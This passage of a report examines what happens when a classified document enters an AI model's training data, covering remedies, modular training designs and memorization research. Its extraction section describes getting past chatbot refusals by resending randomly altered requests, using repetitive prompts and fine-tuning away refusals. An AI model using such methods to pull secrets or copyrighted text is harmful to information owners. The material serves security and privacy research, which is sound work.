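To recognize paraphrases of the report, the filter must also hold the report or something derived from it, which makes the filter itself a classified system. ISOO's notice would bar an agency employee from entering the text into a filter on an ordinary internet-connected AI service. Fingerprints of long passages reveal much less, but they only detect exact copies.

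The last tool is withdrawal, in which the operator turns off access to the model and either keeps the weights in secure storage or destroys them. This immediately stops further disclosure through the service, but users can no longer use the model. Withdrawal makes sense as a first response while the information owner decides what to do.

### A private model on a closed network

Raising the classification works best when an agency controls every copy of the model and everyone who uses the model has a clearance. If an agency fine-tunes a model on an unclassified network and later discovers that the data included a Secret report, it can move the weights to its Secret network, clean the machines they came from and keep using the model.

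The main difficulty is that any answer the model writes might contain part of the report, so staff have to treat it as Secret until someone has reviewed it. The Department of Defense manual requires people who draft derivatively classified documents to keep records of their sources, but a model answering from its weights can't reliably identify where a statement came from, so a reviewer has no source to check it against. The easy solution is to mark everything Secret, including routine summaries that contain nothing sensitive.

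*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an official notice that describes frequent overclassification already occurring in the military and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says overclassified information may not reach the organizations that need it, including allies. In October 2026, the Pentagon ordered a small trial of an AI system that helps classify information, hoping to reduce the problem. Wallin warns that automation could also produce misclassifications faster. If the system worked, it might make reviewing a contaminated model's answers more practical.

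A fine-tuned private model is also the easiest kind to retrain. Repeating the fine-tuning without the report would probably cost much less than running the contaminated version on a separate network for a year. Raising the classification is therefore best as a temporary measure while the agency repeats the fine-tuning. It makes more sense as a lasting remedy when the contamination happened during pretraining and the agency cannot easily get a clean replacement. Even so, the agency would probably want a newer model before long. Michael told reporters that the leading AI company changes every month, maybe every week.

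### A commercial model served to the public

Raising a public chatbot's classification to Secret means withdrawing it from nearly all its customers. The developer could recover some of its investment by continuing to offer the model to cleared users on a government network, where a Secret report in the weights is much less of a problem. It could not serve its other customers until it had a model that didn't contain the report.

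The government may also be unable to impose the new label. The Defense Department's manual applies to the department's organizations, and ISOO's notice applies to federal agencies. Neither covers a developer with no government contract, even though the report remains classified. Officials would have to persuade the developer to cooperate or find another legal basis for restricting a private company's product.

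The likely compromise is to keep the service running with filters and closer monitoring. This can be reasonable if the report is mildly sensitive and already easy to find online, but it means accepting the risk that uncleared users will obtain parts of a Secret document. In the worked example, the model had been available for four months before anyone found the problem. Logs could show some of what it disclosed, but the developer may have deleted many of them under its ordinary privacy policy.

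Withdrawing a popular model without explanation would attract attention, and defense personnel are not allowed to publicly acknowledge a leak of classified information. A developer about to release a successor could avoid much of that attention by retiring the old model on the same day, as companies routinely do. If the successor is months away, the information owner has to weigh the risks of drawing attention to the report against those of leaving the model online.

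### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

Raising the classification protects almost nothing once people have downloaded the weights. The government could declare the weights Secret, but it could not move the downloaded copies to an approved network or check who was using them. Anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out any filter, and the developer has no logs of their questions.

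Under the Defense Department manual, officials may reclassify information that the government has properly declassified and released only if it is "reasonably recoverable". They must know most of the people who hold it, be able to contact them and retrieve it in all its forms, without drawing undue attention to it. This test does not apply to leaks, which remain classified whether or not anyone can recover them. It is still a useful comparison, because restoring secrecy is only realistic while the copies can still be collected, and a widely downloaded model would clearly fail the test.

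The developer can still remove the official download and ask other sites to do the same, which may slow the spread. Agencies can keep the model off their unclassified computers, where it might cause a new spill. Neither step stops an adversary who already has the weights from searching them for the report. The information owner would do better to assume the report is compromised and limit the damage, for instance by changing the radar station's maintenance schedule.

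## The case for keeping sensitive data in removable parts

Retraining, unlearning and raising the classification all start with a finished model whose weights already mix the secret report with everything else. Some researchers would instead train any model that may encounter sensitive data so that the data's influence stays in a known part of the weights. To remove the data, the developer deletes that part. The developer could also switch the part on for cleared users and off for everyone else, so one model could serve both groups.

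*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) offers evidence that ordinary training makes later removal difficult. The researchers trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They used two methods to find and switch off the neurons that stored the repeated stories. Both methods left some of the memorized text in place or damaged the model's general ability, though they did less damage when the repeated text included strings of random tokens. A classified report in plain English is more like the stories than the random tokens. The paper also proves that, in a simplified network, gradient descent stores a memorized example in the same features that serve general knowledge, even when separate space is available.

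### Splitting the training data into shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between models during training. The system then combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. If a sensitive document turns up, the developer removes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This is exact unlearning, because no other model was trained on the document.

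With slicing, the developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage. To remove a document, the developer can then retrain from the checkpoint saved just before the stage that added it. For a single document, this reduces the expected retraining by at most a third compared with retraining the whole shard.

The savings from sharding depend on how many documents the developer has to remove. If *K* documents fall at random among *S* shards, the average share of the shards that needs retraining is

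1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

With 20 shards, the three copies of the Secret report would affect about 14 percent of the shards on average. Retraining those would cost about $2 million, compared with $15 million for the whole model. But 60 documents would affect about 95 percent of the shards, so sharding would save almost nothing. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, the advantage disappeared above about three removal requests per shard.

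The tests split the data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of shopping records, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories of image, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast. The correct category was also missing from the model's top five guesses 19 percentage points more often, because each model had too few examples of each category.

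A language model would probably have the same problem. Each of 20 models would train on 750 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the developer would have to run all 20 to produce each answer. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on one image task to less than a point by starting each shard's model from the same pretrained model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) extends this approach to large models by training small adapters on the shards, but it assumes that all the data to be removed came from fine-tuning. The report in the worked example was in the pretraining data, so the shared starting model would have been trained on it.

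### Experts trained on separate datasets

Random shards make sense when any document might need removing. If an organization already knows which collections are sensitive, it can give each one its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts. The layers of such a model contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token.

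The developer first trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Each private dataset's owner then receives a copy, freezes the public weights and trains one new expert alongside them on its own data. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the developer can combine them without pooling the datasets. To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row of the router.

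The table gives average scores on 24 tests for a version with experts in math, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, all the data, about twice the computation | 51.5 |

Keeping the data separate lowered performance by 3.7 points compared with unrestricted training on all the data. In a larger version with seven private datasets, Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, and its other scores barely changed.

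The guarantee has a small gap because FlexOlmo reached its score of 47.8 using an optional step that tunes the router on public text chosen for its resemblance to the private data. An owner who wanted strict removal would have to repeat that step without the deleted dataset or skip the step, and skipping it lowers the score to 46.7.

An expert in use can also leak its data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 math documents and had them continue each one ten times. With the math expert attached, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly. The public model, which had not trained on them, reproduced 0.1 percent, apparently because some of the text was predictable. Shi and colleagues recommend additional protection for private or sensitive data.

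### Reserving weights for a sensitive subject

Experts and shards require the developer to put every document in the right place. Gradient routing is meant to relax this requirement. The developer trains one model on all the data but controls which weights each example can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added neurons to a small model and directed the updates from text labeled as sensitive to those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

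In Cloud and colleagues' main test, the sensitive data was children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also damaged the model's performance on other stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute the better removal to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labeled stories makes the reserved neurons handle the subject, and those neurons then help with unlabeled stories too, so the other weights learn less from them.

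An attempt to remove virology from a larger model, with 700 million weights, did considerable damage. Deleting the reserved weights raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It treats training data in three ways:

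- Text labeled sensitive changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labeled safe trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no label trains the whole model normally.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, or 20 percent, had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, which was about 0.007 here. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from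 whatever the filter misses.

They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. Masking made training on other subjects 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest test. The model had 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be turned on or off separately, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The modules also worked well together, whereas low-rank adapters trained on the same subjects generally got worse when more than one was active.

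Roland and colleagues measure removal by how much ordinary training would give the same loss on the removed subject. With half the training data unlabeled, their modular model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. For both filtering and adapters, the figure was 85 percent. Part of the 60 percent reflects general language ability that carries over from other text. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with complete labels, the modules performed about as well as filtering.

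None of these methods achieves exact unlearning. In the test with 800 million weights, sensitive batches also updated the shared weights half the time, because this made the modules more useful. Even with stricter masking, sensitive data still indirectly influences the rest of the model. Ghosal and colleagues proved for a simple network that reserved neurons affect how the others learn whenever they take part in the same calculation, so deleting them does not produce the model that would have existed without the data.

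### Memorization sinks

Gradient routing isolates knowledge of whole subjects, whereas Ghosal and colleagues want to isolate the memorized wording of individual texts. They first tried letting repeated texts change only a reserved group of neurons. The model's general performance fell because the other neurons learned nothing from those texts, and it fell further when the researchers deleted the reserved group.

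An alternative lets every text train the shared neurons, which make up 70 percent of the total in one version. The remaining neurons are memorization sinks. Each text has an identification number that activates the same sinks every time the text appears. The shared neurons tend to lose what they memorize from one text as they train on others, but the sinks keep more of it because they are active less often. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

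Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. An ordinary model had a much lower loss on repeated stories than on new ones of the same kind, a sign of memorization. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap without making the model worse on new stories. This is still weak protection for secrets, since up to half of the gap could remain. The researchers have not tested whether an attacker could extract the remaining memorized text. They also focused on exact wording, so the method might remove the report's sentences but leave the model knowing the radar station's maintenance hours.

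The design requires the developer to recognize copies, though no one has to recognize a secret. In a small model, the design still worked when 10 percent of the identification numbers were wrong, but it worked much less well at 50 percent. In the worked example, the developer's search for duplicates missed all three copies of the report, so each copy would probably get a different number.

### An adapter or document store for each clearance level

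A simpler option for an agency that wants to fine-tune a model on files it has already classified is to leave the original model unchanged and train a separate adapter for each clearance level, or better, for each restricted program. The system loads an adapter only for people authorized to see the files it was trained on. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes the danger this is meant to prevent, which is that a NATO model could reproduce a Secret document for a user cleared only for Confidential ones. The paper proposes checking a user's role before consulting any expert or document store.

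*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by treating 21 websites as separate access groups and training an adapter on each. The researchers then had models complete documents from the sites and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Llama 2's perplexity was 2.4 with access to the right adapter and 15.2 without it. For Google's Gemma, the figures were 3.1 and 68.0.

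To remove a document, the agency retrains only the adapter trained on it. Fleshman and colleagues found that this could take up to 80 times less compute than repeating the fine-tuning on all the data. In their test with Llama 2, perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.8 to 11.9. If the agency encrypts each adapter with its own key, it can also discard a whole program's adapter by destroying the key, a method called cryptographic erase.

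Combining adapters is harder. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two adapters that best matched a query, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5, even though the right adapter was usually one of the two. An analyst authorized for three programs might therefore get worse answers by using all three adapters at once.

Separate adapters also don't limit what an authorized user can extract. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents a system called LOCKET, in which a key in the prompt unlocks an adapter, and acknowledges that the key doesn't change what the adapter has learned. The agency has to protect an adapter trained on Secret files as it would any other Secret file.

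A separate document store for each program avoids most of these problems, because an administrator can delete one report without retraining anything. Fleshman and colleagues note that a model can read only a limited amount of retrieved text at once, whereas they trained each adapter on an average of more than 50 million tokens. That is a reason to use adapters for the style and vocabulary of a field. Retrieval is the better choice for individual secrets because it keeps them out of the weights.

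### Differential privacy as a limit set in advance

Differential privacy is an alternative to putting data in a removable part. It limits how much any one example can affect the model, so there should be little to remove. During training, the program computes each example's gradient separately and scales it down if its size exceeds a cap. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

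In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy to train a Google model with a billion weights from scratch. Their guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, a membership test with a 1 percent false alarm rate can detect a sequence that was in the training data at most 7.4 percent of the time.

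The Secret report is much longer than one sequence. Its 20,000 tokens fill about 20, so the three copies fill about 60. Under the standard rule for groups, which *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) sets out, ε is multiplied by the number of examples:

60 × 2 = 120

The factor e^ε is then about 10^52 and δ grows far beyond 1, so the guarantee allows almost any outcome, including a model that recites the report. The total ε could be even higher, because Google's data mixture can include the same document up to seven times.

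An ε of 120 is only an upper limit on the risk, and *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) notes that researchers have proved tighter limits for groups under this kind of training. Practical results are also better than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, although every earlier Gemma model showed some. But they drew these samples from across the training data, so the result is weak evidence about a report spread over 60 sequences.

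A developer could instead apply the limit to all the text from one source, as *Mind the Privacy Unit!* does for individual users during fine-tuning. But the developer would then have to know that the three copies belong together, so missed duplicates would again be a problem.

The protection also makes the model much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On a trivia test, it scored 11, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot replace unlearning, because each example's influence is small but never zero. Setting ε to zero would remove all influence, but the model could not learn anything.

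### Planning ahead, labels and lost performance

The most obvious objection is that a developer has to choose one of these designs before the spill. Supporters can reply that some organizations know in advance that they will handle secrets. If the Pentagon goes ahead with its plan to train models on classified data, it could require a separate adapter or expert for each program from the first day. A commercial developer that trains on the public web is less likely to know this in advance.

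Most of the designs also depend on labels. The table shows what information each design needs and what happens when it is missing or wrong.

| Design | What the developer has to record | If a secret document has no label or the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | The shard that holds each document | No effect. The developer can still remove the document after finding it. |
| Separate experts | The dataset each document belongs to | The document stays in whichever part trained on it. In a similar design that Cloud and colleagues tested, removal failed unless every document had a label. |
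| Gradient routing and masking | Labels for a good share of the sensitive text | The reserved weights take in much of it. Tests covered up to half the labels missing. |
| Memorization sinks | Which texts are copies of each other | No secrecy label is needed. Tests found that 10 percent wrong numbers did little harm and 50 percent did much more. |
| Adapters by clearance | The access group of each document | Everyone who can use the wrong adapter may obtain the document until the agency retrains it. |
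| Differential privacy | The unit of text to protect | No effect, but long or repeated documents weaken the guarantee. |

Gradient routing looks like the best way to handle missing labels, but it was tested on easier cases than a real spill. Shilov and colleagues removed a language and a branch of science, which differ from the rest of the data in vocabulary and subject. A Secret report about a radar station may read much like a published article about one, and it is secret because an official classified it. If the developer has labeled no similar documents, there may be no reserved weights to absorb the report. Leakage also measures general knowledge of a subject, so the shared weights could have memorized a particular sentence even if leakage is low.

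An information owner who insists on exact removal must therefore use shards, experts or adapters. Of these, only shards can remove a document that nobody recognized as sensitive during training, and they are the hardest to use for a large language model.

The loss in performance is easier to defend. If masking made the worked example's training run 6 percent more expensive, it would add about $0.9 million to the $15 million bill. On cost alone, that would be worthwhile if the developer saw more than about a 6 percent chance of having to retrain the whole model because of a spill, and if the information owner accepted deletion of the reserved weights as a remedy. The calculation assumes that results from small models hold for one with 70 billion weights, but the largest model Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion. They also don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching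 a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

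## How much of a document can be extracted from a model

Whether a remedy is worth its cost depends partly on how much of the Secret report people could recover from the contaminated model. Spending $15 million on retraining is hard to defend if nobody can get any of the report out, and leaving the model online is just as hard to defend if anyone can get the whole report for a few dollars' worth of prompts. Published experiments use books, news articles and web pages, so they give only indirect evidence about a classified report.

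Extraction means recovering memorized text from a model. Extracting a text is therefore evidence that the model memorized it, but a model may also have memorized text that nobody can extract.

### The first attacks

According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that people could recover hundreds of exact training passages, some rare and sensitive, from a language model only by sending it prompts and reading its answers. In a 2023 follow-up, Carlini's group found that extraction increased with the size of the model and the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. Researchers still commonly use the same kind of test, in which they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it continues with the other 50 word for word.

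This test rarely works on chatbots, because developers train them to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a repetitive prompt could make ChatGPT depart from its usual behavior and output training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that the longest passage this attack extracted verbatim was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages.

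### The probability of producing a passage

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it may produce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. The standard test misses this because it looks at a single answer, built from the likeliest token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes a probability instead. If a model produces a passage with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is

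1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Under the paper's definition, a passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if the model has at least a *p* chance of producing it at least once in *n* attempts. If the chance on each attempt, *q*, is 0.0001, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of seeing the passage, and about 30,000 give a 95 percent chance.

The value of *q* is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the passage, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A long passage is extractable only if the model assigns a high probability to nearly every token. The table shows this for a passage of 50 tokens.

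| Typical probability per token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 134 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 49,000 |
| 60% | 8 in a trillion | 86 billion |

Short secrets are much easier to extract. In the earlier example, the contaminated model assigned a probability of 60 percent to each of the last 20 tokens in the sentence about the radar station, so *q* was about 1 in 27,000. Someone who typed the first words of the sentence would need about 19,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing the rest.

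Exact matching also underestimates the risk, since a reader learns just as much from a copy with one wrong comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. One of Meta's Llama models produced the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* 14 percent of the time, but one of three nearly identical versions at least 36 percent of the time. Allowing small differences also raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

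### Books in open-weight models

Much of the recent evidence comes from a group around A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Because the weights were available, they could compute this without sampling any answers.

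Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which has as many weights as the model in the worked example and was trained on about as much text. The table shows how much of two novels was in passages that a model would produce with at least the given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
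| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

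Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that researchers could get it to generate nearly the entire 304-page book from the first few words. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. But they could extract only about 0.6 percent of random passages from all of Books3. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular document can be extracted.

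The researchers also tested books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. Their threshold for counting a passage as extracted was one in a thousand, so chance is very unlikely to explain their results.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Developers of commercial chatbots add filters and train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these protections work. They gave four models the opening of a book, asked for the next part, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeded. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

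| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Altered requests needed | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Claude also produced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. All four models date from 2025, and none of the studies described here tested the leading models of late 2026.

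Fine-tuning can also get around a chatbot's refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest exact passage from the three models had more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which they must have memorized during earlier training.

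Liu and colleagues also claim to have recovered up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, but this figure is much less reliable. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that it counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also supplied names and events in the right order, so a model could have produced many short matches without remembering the book. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a control, it still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. In their tests across authors, 77 percent of the words they counted came from matches of fewer than ten words.

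Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. They are the more important result for a spill because they show that anyone allowed to fine-tune a chatbot may be able to undo its refusals.

### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing the sequences. As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

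At that rate, the 70 billion weights in the worked example could hold about 252 billion bits. Divided evenly among 15 trillion training tokens, this is about 0.017 bits per token, or about 340 bits for the 20,000-token report. If ordinary English carries about 3 bits of new information per token for a model that has not seen the text, the report contains about 60,000 bits. An even share would cover only about half a percent of the report, or about 110 tokens.

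The estimate of 3.6 bits is uncertain. It comes from models with at most 20 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the model in the example. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. With these figures, the report's even share would fall to about 190 or 75 bits, respectively.

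Capacity is much less of a limit in fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that one type of adapter could store at least 2 bits per weight when attached to a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold 20 million bits, more than 300 times the information in the report.

### Why some documents take more than their share

Models do not divide their capacity evenly across their training text. A model that can recite a whole book has stored nearly all its information, which by the same arithmetic is about 180 times an even share of capacity. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, so most text gets far less capacity than such a book.

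Repetition is the best-established reason for the difference. Each time a passage appears, training adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to produce it, while training on other text gradually overwrites earlier adjustments. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting book passages, biographies and other texts into training data between 1 and 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset. The models memorized a password that appeared once in a small dataset better than one that appeared once in a large dataset.

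People copy and quote famous books all over the web, so their text is repeated in training data. Liu and colleagues found that the number of Goodreads ratings a book had correlated strongly with their measure of memorization. Repetition may be the main reason Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, although Books3 contained both.

Larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of the tested books than the version with 8 billion weights. But models of similar size can memorize very different amounts, since developers choose different data and training methods. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B had memorized about 6 percent.

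A model needs more storage for unusual text than for ordinary text. It can predict a stock phrase from general patterns in English, but it has to store a code name or serial number individually. Because the model initially gives these tokens a low probability, they also produce larger gradients and larger changes to the weights. A secret report may contain many such details, but the model can lose them if they aren't repeated in training.

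How much a model memorizes also depends on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget sensitive text once it stops appearing, and they recommend putting such data early in training. Achille and colleagues, by contrast, recommend putting data that may need removal near the end. Their approach means less retraining when the data has to be removed, but the model has probably memorized more of it.

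*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found a similar effect in models fine-tuned to rewrite emails containing planted codes. It measured exposure, which reflects how highly a model ranks the real code among all possible ones. For the same number of appearances, exposure was higher when they came later in training, and generally higher when they were 125 updates apart rather than 16. The learning rate complicates this, because developers often reduce it toward the end of training.

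In the same experiment, the model memorized a code much more strongly when the code was redacted from the email it had to rewrite. When the code was visible in that email, the model memorized little of it even after many appearances, presumably because it could copy the code. Partial redaction can therefore be dangerous, because an agency that fine-tuned a model to turn redacted files into complete ones would be training it to fill in the secrets from memory.

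### Text that appears only a few times

Models rarely memorize a passage word for word after seeing it once in pretraining. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) inserted sequences into the training of models with up to 6.9 billion weights and measured how much they could repeat. With batches of 1,024 sequences, a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights was extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from a single appearance. Larger batches reduced memorization further.

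Some apparent exceptions arose because the data contained more copies of the sequence than researchers had noticed. In others, an earlier checkpoint could already produce the sequence before the model had trained on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, adds that models can often reconstruct standard forms and other templated text without having memorized the particular example.

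But a model can sometimes memorize text after a single exposure. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), a model with about 7 billion weights perfectly recalled a few ordinary sentences after training on them once. The training was directly on a small set of study sentences, so it was closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

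These results suggest that the model in the worked example would retain little of the Secret report's exact wording. Its training data included only three copies, each in a very large batch, and had 30 times as much text as Wei and colleagues' largest dataset. The main reason for doubt is that the model has ten times as many weights as the largest one in the single-exposure tests. A document that leaked to three obscure websites should be closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter* in how much can be extracted, but a leaked diplomatic cable that hundreds of newspapers quoted could be closer to *Harry Potter*.

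Fine-tuning on the report is much riskier than pretraining on it. In a fine-tuning set of a billion tokens, one copy would be one part in 50,000, compared with one part in 250 million for all three copies in pretraining. Developers also often train on a fine-tuning set several times. Ahmadi and colleagues' small test, in which a fine-tuned model output the name of a secret software engine, is consistent with this higher risk.

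### Facts without the original wording

Extraction studies mostly measure exact or nearly exact wording because copyright protects wording. For classified information, a single fact can matter more than a page of text. Suppose the radar station's maintenance always starts and ends on the hour and takes place on a fixed day of the week, in a fixed week of the month from the first to the fourth. That allows 24 × 23 × 7 × 4, or 15,456, possible schedules, and identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. Linking it to the right station would take somewhat more. A model that kept only 340 bits of the report could therefore still hold the report's most damaging fact.

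A model can also reveal the contents of a text without reproducing it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered none of the book by their measure, but the model wrote a scene in which a tall, gaunt, pale figure comes out of the trees, as in the original. The researchers saw the same pattern in all four models, whose output often repeated plot elements, themes and characters' names, though they did not measure how frequently.

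An adversary may not need to know the original wording, either. Liu and colleagues' prompts described what happened in a passage without quoting much of it. Of GPT-4o's exact matches of more than 20 words, 40 percent came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt, often a part on a similar subject. The researchers still needed the book to write the summaries, so their experiment does not show how much someone could extract knowing only the general subject of a secret report.

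Short facts are also hard to test for, because a model may guess them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with passages from later entries. When the target was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages exactly. The estimated rate for passages it had not trained on was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could have come from prediction alone. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

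The contaminated model may answer a question about the radar station with a plausible but invented schedule, and an adversary cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is correct. But an adversary with the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the 15,456 possible schedules and see whether one stands out. A short secret in an open-weight model is therefore more vulnerable than the number of attempts needed to sample it would suggest.

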